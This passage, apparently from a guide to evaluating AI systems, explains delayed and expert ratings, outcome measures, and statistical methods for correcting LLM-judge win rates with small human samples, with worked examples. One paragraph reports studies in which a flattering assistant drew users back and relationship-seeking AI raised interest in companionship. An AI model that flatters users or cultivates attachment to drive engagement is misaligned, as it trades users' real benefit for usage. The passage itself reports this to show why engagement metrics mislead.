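Training on delayed ratings has worked in an experiment with real people. After their simulations of a shopping assistant, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants to shop with one of two versions. One version was trained on simulated ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

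| Version trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings showed no clear difference between the two versions, while the later ones differed by more than a point. The researchers had assigned the shopping requirements and revealed the outcome within minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long a company should wait before asking for ratings in practice. Waiting also helps only if users find out what happened. For example, someone who never apologises to a friend may never learn that the friendship could have recovered.

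**More time for fact-checking** has less support, because none of these experiments varied only how long raters had. Telling raters to check is not enough, as the crowd workers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* showed. More time might help raters catch false statements, but it wouldn't show them that a plan's search step leads to the wrong page. For instructions, recipes and code, raters should try the answer before they judge it.

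**Expert review** can catch errors that laypeople miss. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed laypeople medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3, a much older model, without saying which was which. Physicians had labelled some of the AI answers inaccurate. Participants judged 87% of those valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to be a strong case for relying on physicians, though experts have biases too.

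However, the physicians who applied those labels knew that an AI had written the answers. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI's answers much lower on accuracy. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference between the two. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been better than their labels suggested, which is why expert reviewers need the same blinding as other raters.

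Outcome measures come closest to what the developer wants to know, and some are easy to collect. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether code that programmers had accepted was still in their program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and this difference matched the time saved better than acceptance rates did. A company could run the same check in its product without asking users anything.

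The outcome measured has to reflect whether users benefit, but companies often measure how much people use the product. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made participants more willing to come back to the assistant. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with relationship-seeking AI made participants more interested in AI companionship, even as the AI's appeal faded. An A/B test that counts only return visits could favour either kind of assistant for the same reason raters do.

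## How can human ratings and LLM judgments be combined?

An LLM judge can compare thousands of pairs of answers for less money than a human panel, but it may be biased. To correct for this, a developer can have people rate a small random sample of the same pairs, measure how far the judge's win rate on that sample differs from theirs, and adjust the judge's overall win rate by that difference.

### Correcting the judge's average

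Survey statisticians have long used corrections of this kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned them into a general method for using a machine's predictions alongside a few trusted measurements. For a win rate, the estimate is

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on many pairs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the pairs people rated

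Suppose a company has 10,500 pairs of answers from a new model and an old one. The judge compares them all, and people rate a random 500, with no tie option. On the 10,000 pairs that only the judge rated, it prefers the new model 60% of the time. The other 500 pairs come out as follows:

| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer new | 250 | 40 | 290 |
| People prefer old | 60 | 150 | 210 |
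| Total | 310 | 190 | 500 |

In the sample, people chose the new model 20 fewer times than the judge did, a difference of 4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 60% win rate on the other pairs gives a corrected win rate of 56%. The human ratings alone give 58%. The corrected figure is lower because the judge preferred the new model more often in the sample (62%) than in the other pairs, which suggests that the sample happened to suit the new model.

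The company doesn't need to know why the judge is wrong, because a random sample shows the average effect of all its biases together. Correcting for one suspected bias is riskier. In a test on news summaries, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted a judge's verdicts for length, and the judge's score for finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. People preferred longer summaries too, so the adjustment removed useful information.

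The correction is still needed when agreement is high. The judge and the people agreed on 80% of the sample, but if the judge had favored the same model in all 100 disagreements, its win rate would have been off by 20 points. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), treating the verdicts of a judge with a kappa of 0.81 as human ones produced false alarms about 37% of the time, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

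The 95% margin of error for the corrected win rate is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000) = 1.96 × √(0.198 / 500 + 0.24 / 10,000) = 4.0 points

This is barely better than the 4.3 points for the human ratings alone. With a less accurate judge, it could be worse. If human and judge verdicts vary equally, the full correction increases the uncertainty whenever their correlation is below 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

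estimate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the rated pairs)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

where n is the number of pairs people rated and N is the number only the judge rated. Here, λ is 0.14 / (1.05 × 0.24), or 0.56.

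| Method | Win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1.0 |
| People alone | 58% | ±4.3 |
| Full correction | 56% | ±4.0 |
| Best weight | 56.9% | ±3.5 |

The estimate from the LLM judge alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin accounts only for random variation in which pairs the company sampled, not for the judge's bias.

### How many human ratings does a judge save?

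How many human ratings can be saved depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The judge's verdicts can account for a share ρ² of the variation in human verdicts, which leaves only the rest to be estimated from human ratings. With plenty of judge verdicts and the best weight on them, n human ratings give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) human ratings alone.

| Correlation | Value of each human rating | Human ratings saved |
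|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 81% |

When judge verdicts are limited, the formula becomes

effective number of human ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / total number of pairs))

In the example, 80% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only 0.59, so combining the judge's ratings with the 500 human ratings gives an estimate about as precise as 743 human ratings would give alone. If the company had only 1,000 pairs in total, even a judge with a correlation of 0.8 would give an estimate only as precise as one from 735 human ratings.

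Savings in practice have been modest. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined human judgments of summaries and answers with older automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference text, and reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same measure could guarantee a more precise result, so a better formula would not have helped much.

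Part of the problem was disagreement among the raters. If γ is the variance between ratings of the same item divided by the variance between items, each human rating is worth

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is now the correlation with the average rating that a very large panel would give. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect measure would only have doubled the value of each rating. The limit is lower still in the earlier example of choosing between more prompts and more raters, where the variance was 0.15 between votes on the same prompt and 0.09 between prompts. A judge that knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer would make each vote worth only 1.6.

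Asking raters to correct a summary instead of scoring it reduced γ to 0.36, which raises the limit to 3.8. But each correction cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a score, and the amount of editing a summary needs is not quite the same as its quality.

LLM judges have done somewhat better than the older measures. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) added verdicts from GPT-4o mini to small samples of Chatbot Arena votes and estimated Bradley–Terry scores for 20 models. This raised the effective number of votes by 20% to 25%, so the same precision required 17% to 20% fewer human votes.

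In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) found that adding GPT-4's judgments reduced the number of human votes needed to estimate the win rate between two models by 12.2% on Chatbot Arena and 11.9% on MT-Bench. The reduction on MT-Bench was small even though GPT-4 has high agreement with people on that benchmark.

Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. GPT-4 falls short of both thresholds on these tests. Newer judges may do better, but the best judge in DSArena agreed with users on only 67% of pairs. If the judge and the users each chose either side half the time, 67% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 and a saving of about 12%.

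LLM judges may save the fewest human ratings when they evaluate the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied evaluations with two possible verdicts, such as right or wrong. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

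### Sending difficult pairs to people

Another option is to accept the judge's verdict where it is probably right and ask people about the rest. A company then has to predict where the judge will be wrong. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model for each judge, task and quality being scored to predict whether the judge's score will be close to an expert's. It uses the predictions to choose between judges, but a company could also use them to decide when to ask a person. A simpler warning sign is a verdict that changes when the two answers swap places.

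Miranda and colleagues applied this idea to training data in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). Their system assigned each pair of answers to either a human or a language model for judgment. Training on the mixture produced a better model for scoring answers than training on either source alone.

Using the same approach to estimate a win rate requires more care, because the pairs that people rate are no longer a random sample. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 pairs are easy and 2,000 are hard, and the judge prefers the new model in 60% of each. People's win rate is 1 point lower than the judge's on easy pairs and 16 points lower on hard ones. The correct adjustment weights these differences by each group's share of all pairs, so it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−16) = −4 points, which gives a win rate of 56%. If people rate 100 easy pairs and 400 hard ones, and the company averages the differences over those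 500 pairs without reweighting, the adjustment is −13 points and the new model appears to lose, with a win rate of 47%.

The solution is to sample randomly within the easy and hard groups, calculate a correction for each, and weight the corrections by the groups' real shares. But concentrating on hard pairs may not improve precision much. If people and the judge disagree on 15% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones, the best plan for the full correction sends only 28% of the human ratings to hard pairs. This reduces the variance of the correction by about 6% compared with an ordinary random sample. Sending hard pairs to people is more useful when the company needs a good verdict on each pair, for example to study failures.

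The reason a pair is difficult also matters. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges with human raters on whether one sentence follows from another. In one set, all five raters gave the same answer to 58% of the questions. On these, the judge's agreement with the raters was 0.83 by Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 1.00 among the raters themselves. On the questions that divided raters most, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.37, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.04.

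The judge therefore looked better than a person on the divisive questions, but mostly because people agreed so little with one another. Asking one more person to rate such a question would add another unpredictable vote. Human ratings are most useful where people agree with one another and the judge is wrong.

Human raters should not see the LLM judge's verdict before they compare the two responses. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. If a company corrects its judge with ratings from people who saw the verdict first, it will underestimate the judge's errors.

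### Training the judge on human votes

Human votes can also improve the judge. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on existing Chatbot Arena votes and tested them on a chatbot whose answers were not in the training data. One judge, with 8 billion parameters, reduced the number of human votes needed by 8.3% before training and by 24.8% afterwards, twice as much as GPT-4. On MT-Bench, training raised the reduction from 7.5% to 12.6%. Without a correction, the trained judge's win rates were still inaccurate.

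The company should correct a judge with different votes from those it used to train the judge. A judge that has learned the answers to 500 pairs will make few errors on them, so the company will conclude that the judge's verdicts on the other 10,000 need almost no correction. Arawjo warns that the same thing happens if a developer looks at the disagreements and adjusts the judge's prompt.

Setting human ratings aside for training leaves fewer for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid much of this loss by dividing the ratings into groups. They train a model on all the groups but one, measure its errors on the remaining group, and repeat this for each group. Every rating then contributes to both training and correction, but never for the same model.

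### Checking again when the models change

A correction measured on one pair of models may be wrong for the next. If the judge overrates long answers, it will favour a new version that writes more than the old one. If the following version writes less, the judge will underrate it, and subtracting last year's 4-point correction will increase the error.

An LLM judge can rank models in the wrong order when they are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, 84 of which are right. Model A gets those 84 right and 4 others, while model B gets them right and 10 others. On the rest, each model makes the same mistakes as the judge. The judge marks the extra right answers wrong and the shared mistakes correct, so it gives A 96 points and B 90, although their real scores are 88 and 94. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal happens whenever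 a judge marks yes-or-no questions this way for models that correctly answer every question it does, plus some it gets wrong.

Companies should therefore collect a fresh random sample of human ratings for each new comparison. Small samples are poor at detecting a change in the correction, so a company that collects only a few ratings and keeps the old correction unless it has clearly changed may keep one that is out of date. With 500 ratings each time and the disagreement rate in the first example, the correction would have to move by about 5.5 points for the change to be statistically significant. A judge's bias could fall from 4 points to zero and the company could miss it.

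### When the raters themselves are wrong about users

All these methods estimate how the raters would have voted if they had judged every pair. If hired raters would prefer the new model 56% of the time but users would prefer it only 49% of the time, more data will narrow the margin of error around 56%. Training the judge on those raters' votes will reproduce the same error.

To estimate users' preferences, the company has to use users' verdicts as the trusted ratings. It could ask 500 users to compare two answers to their own prompts, then use an LLM judge, hired raters or both to predict other users' verdicts. The same formula then measures how much the judge and the raters each help. If hired raters' verdicts correlate at 0.6 with users' and the judge's at 0.5, each user's verdict counts as 1.56 verdicts with the raters' help and 1.33 with the judge's, assuming that both rate thousands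 of other pairs. The judge might still be the better choice, because thousands of human ratings cost far more. A company can also use A/B results as the trusted measure, as Meta did when it fitted its formula to past experiments.

User feedback is harder to sample randomly than hired raters' judgments, because users can ignore the request. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the margins of error may be wrong if the trusted ratings don't represent the cases the company wants to know about. For example, a correction based on Copilot Arena's votes would give too much weight to sessions in which the models were fast.
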